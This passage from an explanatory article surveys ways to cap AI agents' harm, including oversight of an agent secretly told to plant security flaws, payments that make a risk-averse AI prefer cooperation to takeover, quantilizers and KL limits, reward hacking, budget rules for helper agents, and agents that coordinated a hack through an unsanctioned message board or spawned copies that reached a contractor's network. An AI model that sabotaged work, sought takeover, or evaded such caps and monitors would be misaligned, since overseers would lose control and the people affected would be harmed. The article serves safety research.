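$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

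If every other action differs from the baseline in at least one overseer's score, a high enough weight $\bar\lambda$ makes the agent always choose the baseline. The method assumes that the baseline causes no loss, so the weight falls whenever it reaches $\bar\lambda$ and never rises above $\bar\lambda + \eta$. The excess over the target $\alpha$ is therefore at most $(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0 + \eta)/(\eta T)$. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1, the starting weight $\lambda_0$ is 0, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 5 per cent, the guaranteed limit is 16 per cent after 100 decisions and 6.1 per cent after 1,000.

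In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three possible fixes for each of 300 real software problems, putting a different amount of effort into each fix. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the fixes, and each copy saw only four randomly chosen files from the project. The least thorough fix, which never included a planted flaw, was the baseline.

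| Method | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system came close to its targets, but the agent solved far fewer problems than it could have. With a 5 per cent target, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than the baseline did, out of a possible gain of 17. The system also adapted well when the risk changed. In another test with the same target, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through, and the rate of flawed fixes during the dangerous period was 6.1 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

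Caution sometimes reduced the agent's reward by less. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure with ethical choices, a target of 15 per cent reduced the violation rate from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, a target of 10 per cent reduced the violation rate from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent, but the agent kept only 76 per cent of its reward.

A further test compared the method with Turner's fixed penalty. An agent crossed a grid while trying not to harm animals, which were common in summer and rare in winter. The overseers' scores in this test were true attainable utilities, so the methods differed mainly in whether the penalty weight could change. At nearly equal violation rates, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable penalty and 62 with the fixed one. In one winter comparison, the agent with the fixed penalty waited for as many as 33 steps in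 a row, visited 19 squares and had a harm total of 19. The agent with the adjustable penalty visited 36 squares and had a harm total of 55. The adjustable penalty let the agent use its permitted violations where they gained more reward, but it didn't necessarily reduce harm.

The method has two gaps as a safeguard for unlisted attributes. The system has to observe the loss after each decision, so someone must already know what to look for. And because $\alpha$ limits only an average, a target of 5 per cent allows about 500 violations in 10,000 decisions. *Calibrating Conservatism* acknowledges that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, where one violation may be too many.

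### An agent that wants less

Another approach is to change how much the agent values additional resources. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to prefer 40 dollars for sure to an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The gamble pays 50 dollars on average, but such an AI values each extra dollar less than the one before.

As an ideal, they suggest the utility function

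$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ now sets how strongly it avoids risk. When $\alpha$ is 0.01, 40 dollars has a utility of about 0.33, while the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.32. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never reaches 1. It also doesn't become bolder as it gets richer, because with this function the choice between two gambles doesn't depend on existing wealth.

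The purpose is to make cooperation more attractive than rebellion, even if the AI turns out to have the wrong goals. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, and gets nothing if it fails. An AI that valued every resource equally would cooperate only if people offered it more than half the universe. The risk-averse AI gets a utility of almost 1 from a successful takeover, so rebelling has an expected utility of about 0.5. If it believes there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it $x$ dollars for cooperating, it prefers to cooperate when

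$$0.51(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5,$$

which requires a payment of about 394 dollars. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. Even if the AI were 10,000 times less risk-averse, about 3.94 million dollars would be enough.

More risk aversion isn't always better. An AI that was too risk-averse would choose a 99 per cent chance of stealing 10 dollars over a 51 per cent chance of getting 394 dollars by cooperating. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the AI cooperates.

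The AI could still do ambitious work for other people. Thornley and MacAskill compare it to a hedge fund trader who is cautious with personal savings but whose bonus rewards taking risks with the fund's money. Work that people can't easily judge is harder to buy from the AI, since it could do the work badly and still get paid. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment until people can evaluate the work, and auditing some of it in the meantime.

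This kind of AI is similar to an agent with a saturating goal and shares some of its weaknesses. It avoids large gambles but still prefers more resources to fewer. If it could safely earn another 10 dollars by selling private records, it would have a reason to sell them unless another part of its goal or its payment scheme gave it a stronger reason not to. The proposal sets no limit $B$ on what the AI may use, so the harm bound of $h \times B$ doesn't apply. It protects against desperate attempts to seize a great deal, but the AI may still cause harm when doing so is an easy and reliable way to gain resources.

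Paying an AI also stops working if the AI is confident enough that a rebellion would succeed. An AI that was certain of receiving 800 dollars would have a utility of about 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was higher than 99.97 per cent. A sufficiently powerful AI might be that confident. Critics argue that the proposal could therefore delay takeover attempts until they are more likely to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments may not restrain extremely powerful AIs, but they expect less powerful ones to come first. People could pay these weaker AIs to reveal their real goals and help with safety research.

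A risk-averse AI may also give too much weight to avoiding disaster. If its only goal were human welfare, it might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of a terrible future. In an extreme case, it might try to make humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

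The largest uncertainty is whether training would work. Developers can offer an AI real choices between small sums, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. An AI with other aims might also pretend to be risk-averse during training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes experiments that used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously when the stakes were low. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. This result is encouraging, but a small model's choices between gambles are weak evidence of what a capable agent would do if it could gain real power.

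### Written rules about resources and influence

Thornley and MacAskill also suggest writing risk aversion into the documents that describe how a company wants its AI to behave, then using those documents in training. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are two such documents. Thornley and MacAskill loosely describe the companies' current aim as an AI that follows instructions within certain constraints.

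A written rule can cover forms of influence that are hard to measure. A developer could tell an AI not to collect passwords, favours or authority that its task doesn't require, and the AI could apply the rule to situations nobody had anticipated. But this rule doesn't set a fixed total, so if the task needs a million dollars, the AI may take a million dollars. The AI also has to judge what the task needs, and a badly trained AI may judge wrongly or ignore the rule. A spending meter with a cutoff doesn't depend on the AI's judgment or obedience.

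## Caps on departure from trusted behaviour

Designers have to measure something about the world to cap an agent's spending, change or influence. They could instead limit how far the agent departs from behaviour that people already accept. Suppose a platform's human editors have arranged its front page thousands of times without doing serious harm. Designers could let the ranking software look for better front pages, but only among those the editors could plausibly have produced. The editors' habits already protect community well-being to some degree, so the designers wouldn't need to measure it or even think of it.

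The designers need a trusted distribution, which gives the probability of each action under the accepted behaviour. They might estimate it from the editors' records or train a model to imitate the editors. The cap then limits how much more likely the agent can make any action than it is under the trusted distribution, or how much the agent's probabilities can differ from the trusted ones overall.

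### The quantilizer guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015, while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If the editors were equally likely to produce any of 10,000 front pages, a quantilizer choosing from the best-scoring fraction $q = 0.01$ would pick one of the top 100 at random. If one of those 10,000 pages would start a dangerous rumour, the quantilizer would choose it at most 1 per cent of the time. An agent that always took the best-scoring page would choose it every time if it scored best.

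Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution, and $P(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards the lower-scoring actions and scales up the rest by $1/q$, so $P(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every action. If $c(a)$ is any cost that is never negative, then

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the expected harm under the trusted distribution. This holds for every such harm at once, including harm to attributes nobody listed. With $q = 0.01$, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution has at most a one-in-10,000 chance under the quantilizer. Unlike the bound on resource use, $h \times B$, which limits harm to a fixed amount, this bound is a multiple of the harm that trusted behaviour already does.

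MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. If only one action is harmful, an agent can keep expected harm within $1/q$ times its trusted level only by keeping the probability of that action within $1/q$ times its trusted level. The designers don't know which action is harmful, so the limit has to apply to every action. The agent then scores highest by giving the best actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

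A simple way to get the same guarantee is to draw 100 plans from the trusted distribution and use the best one. Each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being the disaster, so the chance that any of the 100 is the disaster is at most one in 10,000.

### Choosing how hard to optimise

A smaller $q$ gives a higher score but a weaker guarantee. Suppose scores under the trusted distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and trusted behaviour causes an average of 0.5 points of hidden harm. A quantilizer's average score is $100 - 50q$, and its average hidden harm is at most $0.5/q$. Imitating the trusted behaviour exactly ($q = 1$) guarantees an average net value of 49.5. The guarantee reaches its maximum of 90 at $q = 0.1$ and falls back to 49.5 at $q = 0.01$. The designers need an estimate of the hidden harm to find the best $q$, much as they need an estimate of $h$ to set a spending cap.

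The essay *When to use quantilization* compares quantilization with its alternatives. If hidden harm can't exceed a known limit, the agent might as well take the best-scoring action, because the limit applies whatever it does. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Quantilizers do best when hidden effects can be much worse than expected but not much better.

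This matters because ordinary actions can have large effects that nobody foresees. Suppose 1 per cent of the editors' choices bring a hidden benefit of 100 points and another 1 per cent do 100 points of hidden harm, so the effects cancel out on average. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ might pick only the harmful choices, if those score best, and lose 100 points on average. People would then have been better off with the editors, even though the cost guarantee still holds, because it allows up to 100 times the editors' average harm of 1 point.

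### Limiting the average departure

Developers of language models more often use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. They train a base model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward while discouraging a large KL divergence from the base model. The formula is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\gamma) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{\gamma(a)},$$

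and its unit is the nat. The logarithm measures how much more likely the agent has made an action. A quantilizer limits this increase for every action, but a KL limit applies only to the average, so an agent can offset a huge increase for one action by leaving most of its behaviour unchanged.

To see how much this weakens the protection, divide all outcomes into a disaster and everything else. Let the disaster have probability $p$ under the trusted distribution and $P$ under the agent. Grouping outcomes can't increase KL divergence, so a limit of $D$ nats implies

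$$P\ln\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p} \le D.$$

The part of the left-hand side that doesn't involve $p$ is $P\ln P + (1-P)\ln(1-P)$, which is never below $-\ln 2$. The term $-(1-P)\ln(1-p)$ is never negative, so we can drop it. That leaves $P\ln(1/p) - \ln 2 \le D$, or

$$P \le \frac{D + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

The table gives the highest chance of a disaster that each guarantee allows.

| Chance under the trusted distribution | Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | KL limit of 1 nat | KL limit of 4.6 nats | KL limit of 10 nats |
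|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 10% | 25% | 77% | 100% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 12% | 38% | 77% |
| One in a billion | 0.00001% | 8% | 26% | 52% |

A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a KL divergence from the trusted distribution of at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats therefore allows everything the quantilizer does, but it also lets an agent cause a disaster about 38 per cent of the time when the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution. If the disaster were 1,000 times rarer under that distribution, the quantilizer's maximum chance of causing it would also fall by a factor of 1,000, but the maximum chance under the KL limit would fall by only a third.

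A KL penalty is weaker still if the reward is wrong. The agent maximises its expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and setting the derivative for each action to zero, as in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), gives

$$P(a) \propto \gamma(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reward mistakenly gives the one-in-a-million disaster 10 points more than everything else. The disaster's probability rises to about 2 per cent, or to 99.8 per cent if the mistaken bonus is 20 points. Cross and colleagues use the same formula as one model of an optimiser with power $1/\beta$, so weakening the penalty has the same effect as making the agent a stronger optimiser.

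Some designs penalise only the log-probability of the action the agent picks, instead of comparing whole distributions. *When to use quantilization* warns that such agents tend to settle on one fixed action. That action could do unlimited hidden harm.

### Rewards with extreme errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty can make up for a faulty reward. They treated the reward as true utility plus an error, and found that this depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $x$ grows. Financial returns are a familiar example.

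They prove that if rewards under the base model are heavy-tailed, an agent can reach any average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1, so the average reward is 1.5. The agent could raise the chance of a reward above a million from one in $10^{18}$ to one in 10,000 and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would then exceed 100 with a KL divergence of only about 0.003 nats, but people would gain almost nothing if the extreme rewards came from errors.

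Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic because optimisation brings no benefit, not because the world ends up worse than under the base model. But the same mathematics applies to harm. If the harm done by trusted behaviour followed this distribution, an agent could make the average harm arbitrarily high within the same 0.003 nats. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could not raise it above 150.

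KL penalties can work when errors are light-tailed. If utility has no upper limit, and utility and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, then relaxing the penalty makes utility grow without limit. To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The results mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that Starling scored unusually highly, but found none that would raise the average reward much for a small KL divergence. Producing the best input 1 per cent of the time would have required more than 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

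However, the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and light tails aren't enough without it. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers accurately but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers that the model overrates, and harder optimisation selects more of them. Kwa and colleagues think something like this could explain why true performance fell under strong optimisation in earlier experiments. They conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why current training methods work as well as they do.

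Heavy-tailed errors in the reward can also be a problem for a quantilizer. Kwa and colleagues considered an agent that chooses at random among outcomes whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of utility and have much heavier tails than utility does, raising the threshold eventually brings average utility back to the base model's level. Lowering a quantilizer's $q$ has much the same effect, so past some point, lowering it further weakens the guarantee for no gain.

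Developers could avoid the problem by putting upper and lower limits on the reward, but a stock-trading agent with such a reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### When the trusted distribution is a prediction

The calculations above assume that the designers know the trusted distribution. In practice, they usually have only a model that predicts what trusted people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to this model while behaving in ways those people never would.

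In the simplest version of the problem, the model may give a small probability to something people never do. If the agent copies the model exactly, its KL divergence from the model is zero, but its KL divergence from human behaviour is infinite. Training the model on human behaviour penalises it heavily for ruling out things people do, but only lightly for giving a small probability to things they don't do.

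Their main theorem concerns unfamiliar situations. It assumes an ideal predictor that gives some weight to every computable pattern of behaviour, and more to simpler ones. One such pattern is "act as people normally do until event E happens, then do whatever earns the most reward". If this takes 20 more bits to describe than normal behaviour alone, it starts with about a millionth of the weight of normal behaviour, because the predictor halves a pattern's weight for each extra bit. Until E happens, both patterns make the same predictions, so no amount of data can lower the second pattern's relative weight. Once E happens, the agent can follow that pattern permanently, and its total departure from the predictor will be about 14 nats however long it continues.

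More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral played both a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher when the student's replies had a positive tone. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it once it found a good enough strategy or never learned anything. The researchers therefore built the limit into the agent, with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens.

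With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and once both sides were silent, staying silent used almost none of the agent's budget. Agents with 10 nats did this less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated the original teacher above the 10-nat agents in 85 per cent of comparisons and above the 20-nat agents in 89 per cent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep saying nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats, which suggests that the agents were more than 10 nats from human behaviour.

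The experiment was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It confirmed that an agent can use a modest budget to move a predictive model into a simple pattern and keep it there, but it did not test whether reward-maximising plans are generally simple, which the theorem relies on.

Total variation would be a worse measure to cap than KL divergence. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets the agent move 10 per cent of its probability to any action, including one that trusted people never take. A limit on KL divergence prevents the agent from taking any action that has zero probability under the model of trusted behaviour. A quantilizer does too, but it still has the prediction problem. If the model gives a one-in-a-million chance to something no person would do, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ might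 do it once in 10,000 tries.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor. It keeps every explanation of human behaviour that remains reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 5 per cent, 1 per cent and zero, the predictor uses zero. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among those it keeps, a KL limit measured from this predictor is at least as strict as one measured from the people. The agent needs less and less help over time, but nobody yet knows how to build such a predictor efficiently.

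### Repeated choices

A small risk per decision adds up when software makes many decisions. An editor who makes ten decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, would cause one about every 270 years. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that made a million such decisions a day could cause 100 disasters a day.

A series of choices can also be dangerous even if each choice is harmless on its own. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share each minute, and the trusted distribution makes both equally likely. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ can always choose the better option, which at most doubles the probability of any single trade. But any particular sequence of 20 trades has about a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution, and the agent could carry it out every time. If that sequence triggered a crash, the limit on each trade would give almost no protection.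 In general, $n$ choices can multiply the probability of a sequence by $1/q^n$.

Designers can avoid this by applying the quantilizer once to the agent's entire plan, so that the factor of $1/q$ covers everything it does. The agent then has to plan for every situation it might meet. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequential decisions and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But it assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. The trading example violates that assumption, because all the harm comes from the combination of decisions.

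A KL limit should also cover total divergence. Cohen and colleagues found that when they lengthened the conversations but kept the total budget the same, the silence was about as frequent with a 10-nat budget and more frequent with a 20-nat budget, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A limit of 0.1 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over 10,000 tokens.

### Good actions that nobody takes

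These guarantees depend on a well-chosen trusted distribution. If the editors were slowly damaging the community's well-being, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could do up to 100 times as much damage and still meet its guarantee. MIRI hopes the trusted distribution will make dangerous strategies rare, such as seizing resources or handing the task to a maximiser. That may become less true as people hand more of their work to capable AI agents, since starting an agent would no longer be unusual.

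These limits restrict good actions as much as bad ones. If the editors have a one-in-a-billion chance of thinking of a brilliant new format, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has at most a one-in-10-million chance of using it. An action with no chance under the trusted distribution stays impossible, however valuable it might be. Designers could include more unusual actions in the distribution, but they would have to know those actions were safe. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach would limit superhuman ability, and aim for an agent that is "decently superhuman" and avoids catastrophe.

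## What the account must cover: helpers, fleets, growth and time

The harm bound of $h \times B$ holds only if $B$ counts everything that could do the harm. If a company lets an agent spend 1,000 dollars, and each dollar can do at most 2 dollars of harm, the worst loss is 2,000 dollars. But if the agent can start ten helpers with 1,000 dollars each, the eleven agents could do 22,000 dollars of harm without any exceeding its limit. The bound also fails if the agent can earn more money and spend it, or if it gets a new 1,000 dollars every morning. Designers have to decide which agents, which resources and what period the total covers.

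### Helpers and the parent's budget

*Agent Contracts* uses a conservation law under which the budgets an agent gives its helpers can't add up to more than its own. Suppose a coordinating agent has 100,000 tokens. It keeps 10,000 in reserve and gives 30,000 each to a researcher, an analyst and a writer. If the researcher finishes after using 18,000, the other 12,000 return to the pool, and the coordinator can now give out up to 22,000, including its reserve. The researcher can start helpers too, but their budgets must come out of its own 30,000.

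The law also has to count what the parent spends. If the researcher used 10,000 tokens itself and still passed on all 30,000, its branch could use 40,000. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* therefore requires

$$c_A + \sum_j B_j \le B_A,$$

where $c_A$ is what agent $A$ spends itself, $B_A$ is its budget, and the $B_j$ are its helpers' budgets. The proof that this is enough starts with agents that have no helpers, which stay within their budgets because the system meters them. An agent one level up spends $c_A$, and its helpers spend at most the sum of the $B_j$, so the whole branch stays within $B_A$. Repeating the step up to the first agent shows that the entire tree stays within the original budget, however many helpers there are.

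In the fifty-topic test described earlier, the software checked the sum before handing out any budget, so the lack of violations shows that the check worked, not that the agents were restrained. The law also covers only what agents hand out, and one agent in that test overran its budget by 16,000 tokens. A typical reserve, which Ye and Tan put at 10 to 15 per cent, would have been at most 15,000 of the 100,000 tokens the three agents shared, slightly less than the overrun.

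Some systems pass limits down to helpers without adding up what the helpers spend. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for proving which agent authorised which, attaches a spending ceiling to each digital permit. An agent with a 50-cent permit could give ten helpers valid 50-cent permits, and the protocol leaves the surrounding software to detect that the total has reached 5 dollars. *AESP* (2026), a payment system for agents, prevents this by reserving each helper's limit from its parent agent's remaining budget and charging every payment a helper makes to the parent as well. A person must also approve each new helper, and a parent can't approve its helpers' requests.

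Agents can overspend a correctly divided budget when messages get lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a coordinator that can make two payments and gives one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost, so the system assumes that A has failed and returns its unit to the coordinator. B spends that unit, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have now made three payments on a budget of two, although every allocation obeyed the conservation law.

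Zhu and Wang would keep A's unit charged until there is proof that the payment did or didn't happen. Elapsed time doesn't count as proof. If proof never arrives, the system writes the unit off. This can waste budget, but it prevents two payments from using the same unit. They also show that when two groups of agents lose contact, a shared unit can't safely remain available to both. If the groups have ten payments between them, the system has to divide the ten in advance. Their proofs assume that every payment passes through a gateway that checks it, and they tested the design on small models and in a two-process experiment, not in a working business.

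A shared account can also limit what agents disclose. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and a company's database and counts the distinct facts it releases. The original task and all its helpers share one limit, so if the limit is 100 facts, ten helpers can obtain only 100 between them. A fact requested twice counts once. Refusing a request can also reveal something, but FactGate limits refusals separately for each task, so by default a group of ten tasks sharing one fact limit could receive up to 1,280 refusals. The fact limit also doesn't cover what an agent could infer from the facts it has.

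### Influence that a second agent holds

Stuart Armstrong has argued that helpers are a more basic problem for caps on influence. Attainable utility preservation measures what one agent could achieve. If a second agent gains power and uses it for the same goal, the first agent's measured influence may hardly change. For example, if the first agent's average attainable utility rises from 0.30 to 0.31 while its helper's rises from 0 to 0.80, the measured change is 0.01. Giving the helper a copy of the rule may not solve this, because the copy still refers to the first agent's power.

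One reply is that a powerful helper would usually make the first agent more powerful too, since the first agent could ask it for help with almost any goal. Measuring the first agent's power across a wide enough range of goals should then detect the helper. Armstrong answers that nobody has proved that this always happens, and that a very capable agent might find an exception.

Measures of change to the world are less vulnerable. Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables would register a disturbance on the Shanghai stock exchange whichever agent caused it, but only once the helper began to act. The baseline also matters, because a stepwise baseline can leave out what a helper does later, while a baseline in which the first agent had never acted would include it.

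Designers could measure the combined power of an agent and every agent it creates or directs. That would work in the example above, but they would need a reliable way to tell which agents belong to the group.

### Fleets that act at the same time

Agents can exceed a limit together even if none of them created the others. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Bardia Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler simulate fifty purchasing agents that work for one company. Each agent buys for a different product line, can place orders of up to $50,000, and has a limit on how often it can order. The company is willing to risk $250,000 a day. The agents usually buy independently, but when a supplier's prices jump, all of them have a reason to buy at once.

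The simulation counts only losses that the company can't recover by cancelling or reselling, which average 25 per cent of an order's value. In the first system, each agent checks its own limits. The second system adds an account that all the agents share. It deducts 52 per cent of each order's value from this account, because only about one order in twenty should lose more than that. A $20,000 order uses $10,400 of the account, so the system would approve 24 such orders and refuse the next.

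When the agents checked only their own limits, every order was within the rules, yet the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The factor rose to 9.7 with 200 agents and to 48 with 1,000, or about $12 million in losses. With the shared account, no run of the main test exceeded the limit. Losses averaged about 0.48 times the limit for every fleet size, because the account charges 52 per cent for orders that lose 25 per cent on average.

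The factor of 48 depends on Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's choices. They kept the company's limit fixed as the fleet grew, so losses rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the limit without any shared account. The simulation is good evidence that individual limits don't control a total, but the size of the overrun in a real company would depend on how many agents it ran and how often they acted together.

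To see whether agents act together, the researchers analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. The outside actions agents took depended largely on their task. But when agents doing different jobs encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84 per cent of them took the same outside action. Real agents can also coordinate deliberately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

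Checking the account before each order is more effective than stopping the fleet after losses appear. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit when a circuit breaker detected them instantly, and 2.2 times the limit when it detected them fifty time steps late.

### Setting the price of each action

The shared account limits charges, so it limits losses only if the charges are high enough. This is the problem of estimating $h$ again. When charges were half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32 per cent of runs. Charging too much is safer, but at four times the correct charge, the agents completed only 5 per cent of the business they proposed.

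Misclassifying an action can also make its charge wrong. In one test, a group of agents labelled final transfers as refundable, which lowered the charge, and losses exceeded the limit in 77 per cent of runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose that the system assign the label itself and charge anything it can't identify at the highest matching rate.

Correlated losses are harder to price. When many agents buy the same goods at once, the company may struggle to resell any of them. In a simulation of such a rush, the average recovery fell from 75 to 25 per cent. A $20,000 order then lost $15,000 on average, but the account still charged $10,400. Losses exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs, even though the account showed no problem. Raising the charges during the rush worked only if the system reacted almost immediately. In a rush lasting fifty time steps, a delay of five still let losses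 exceed the limit in 39 per cent of runs, and a delay of ten was no better than not reacting.

The paper leaves this problem open. A designer could count every order against the cap as if all the others would fail with it, but that would block a great deal of harmless work. If each order is counted as if it stood alone, the total can be far too low when orders fail together, which is when it matters most.

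### When each agent would have done the other's work

A cap on change or influence has a further problem with groups of agents, because it compares what happens with a baseline. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing this problem, which can arise when one agent serves as another's backup. Suppose two agents have the same task, and either would finish it if the other stopped. Each agent's impact is measured against what would happen if it did nothing. Since the other agent would then do the work, each counts its own impact as almost zero, even though together they may have changed a great deal.

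Let $f(S)$ be the change to the world when the agents in group $S$ act, and suppose the task changes the world by 100 units. Then $f(\{1\})$, $f(\{2\})$ and $f(\{1,2\})$ are all 100. The first agent measures its impact as

$$f(\{1,2\}) - f(\{2\}) = 100 - 100 = 0,$$

and the second gets the same answer. A cap of 10 units on each agent would allow the whole change.

The two AIs described earlier, which aim a laser at an asteroid, each calculate zero impact by making the opposite assumption, that the other is switched off. One coordinate alone accomplishes nothing, so $f(\{1\})$ and $f(\{2\})$ are both 0, while $f(\{1,2\})$ is 100. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by telling each agent what to assume about the other. They have to compare the world where both agents act with the world where neither does. The difference, $f(\{1,2\}) - f(\varnothing)$, is 100 in both examples.

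The absence of a whole group of agents may be a poor baseline for judging the group's actions. A hospital that could manage well without any one of its agents might be in serious trouble if it lost them all. If the group's actions were compared with that emergency, the agents could do considerable harm before anything counted against them. Designers would need to keep a safe fallback available for the whole group, such as a return to human staff.

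Spending caps avoid the problem because they don't need a baseline. If two agents spend $50 each, together they have spent $100, whatever either would have done without the other.

Arbital suggests that the backup problem may be part of the wider problem of how a low-impact agent can modify itself or create successors without losing its restrictions.

### Growth

A limit on what an agent starts with is much weaker than a limit on everything it later acquires. Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and each month spends all its money, then earns it back with a 10 per cent profit. The table compares three rules over five years.

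| Rule | Most it spends in any one month | Total spending over five years |
|---|---|---|
| It may start with no more than $1,000 | About $277,000 | About $3.03 million |
| It may never hold more than $1,000 | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| It may never spend more than $1,000 in all | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The first rule requires the agent to comply with its cap only on the first day. The second rule makes it hand over its profits every month, which prevents a single enormous purchase, but the agent can still do harm month after month. Only the third rule fixes $B$ for the whole five years, but it could end the agent's work in the first month.

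An agent can acquire more than money. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) includes computing power, licences and permissions among an agent's resources. With more computing power, an agent can run more copies of itself and reason for longer. An account that covers only cash would leave out this growth and the effect of falling prices. If the cost of a given amount of AI work halved every year, $1,000 would buy 32 times as much after five years, and the harm an agent could do with each dollar might also rise.

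Arbel and colleagues focus on resources for a different reason, which is that they want the law to hold AI agents to account, but agents are hard to identify. In their opening story, a household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection and brings in agents from other companies. Months later, investigators find that some of these agents gained access to a defence contractor's network. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many there were. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law can still influence such agents through their resources, because no agent can pursue a goal without money, energy and computing power.

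Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an A-corp, which AIs would run and people would own. It would hold the AIs' property and sign their actions with a digital certificate, and a court could take its property if it caused harm. Designers could then cap what the A-corp holds without deciding whether seventeen copies of an AI are one agent or seventeen. They would still have to add up the holdings of all the A-corps that belong to one owner. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding new entities to discourage people from creating huge numbers of them, but a cap on each entity would give owners a new reason to do so.

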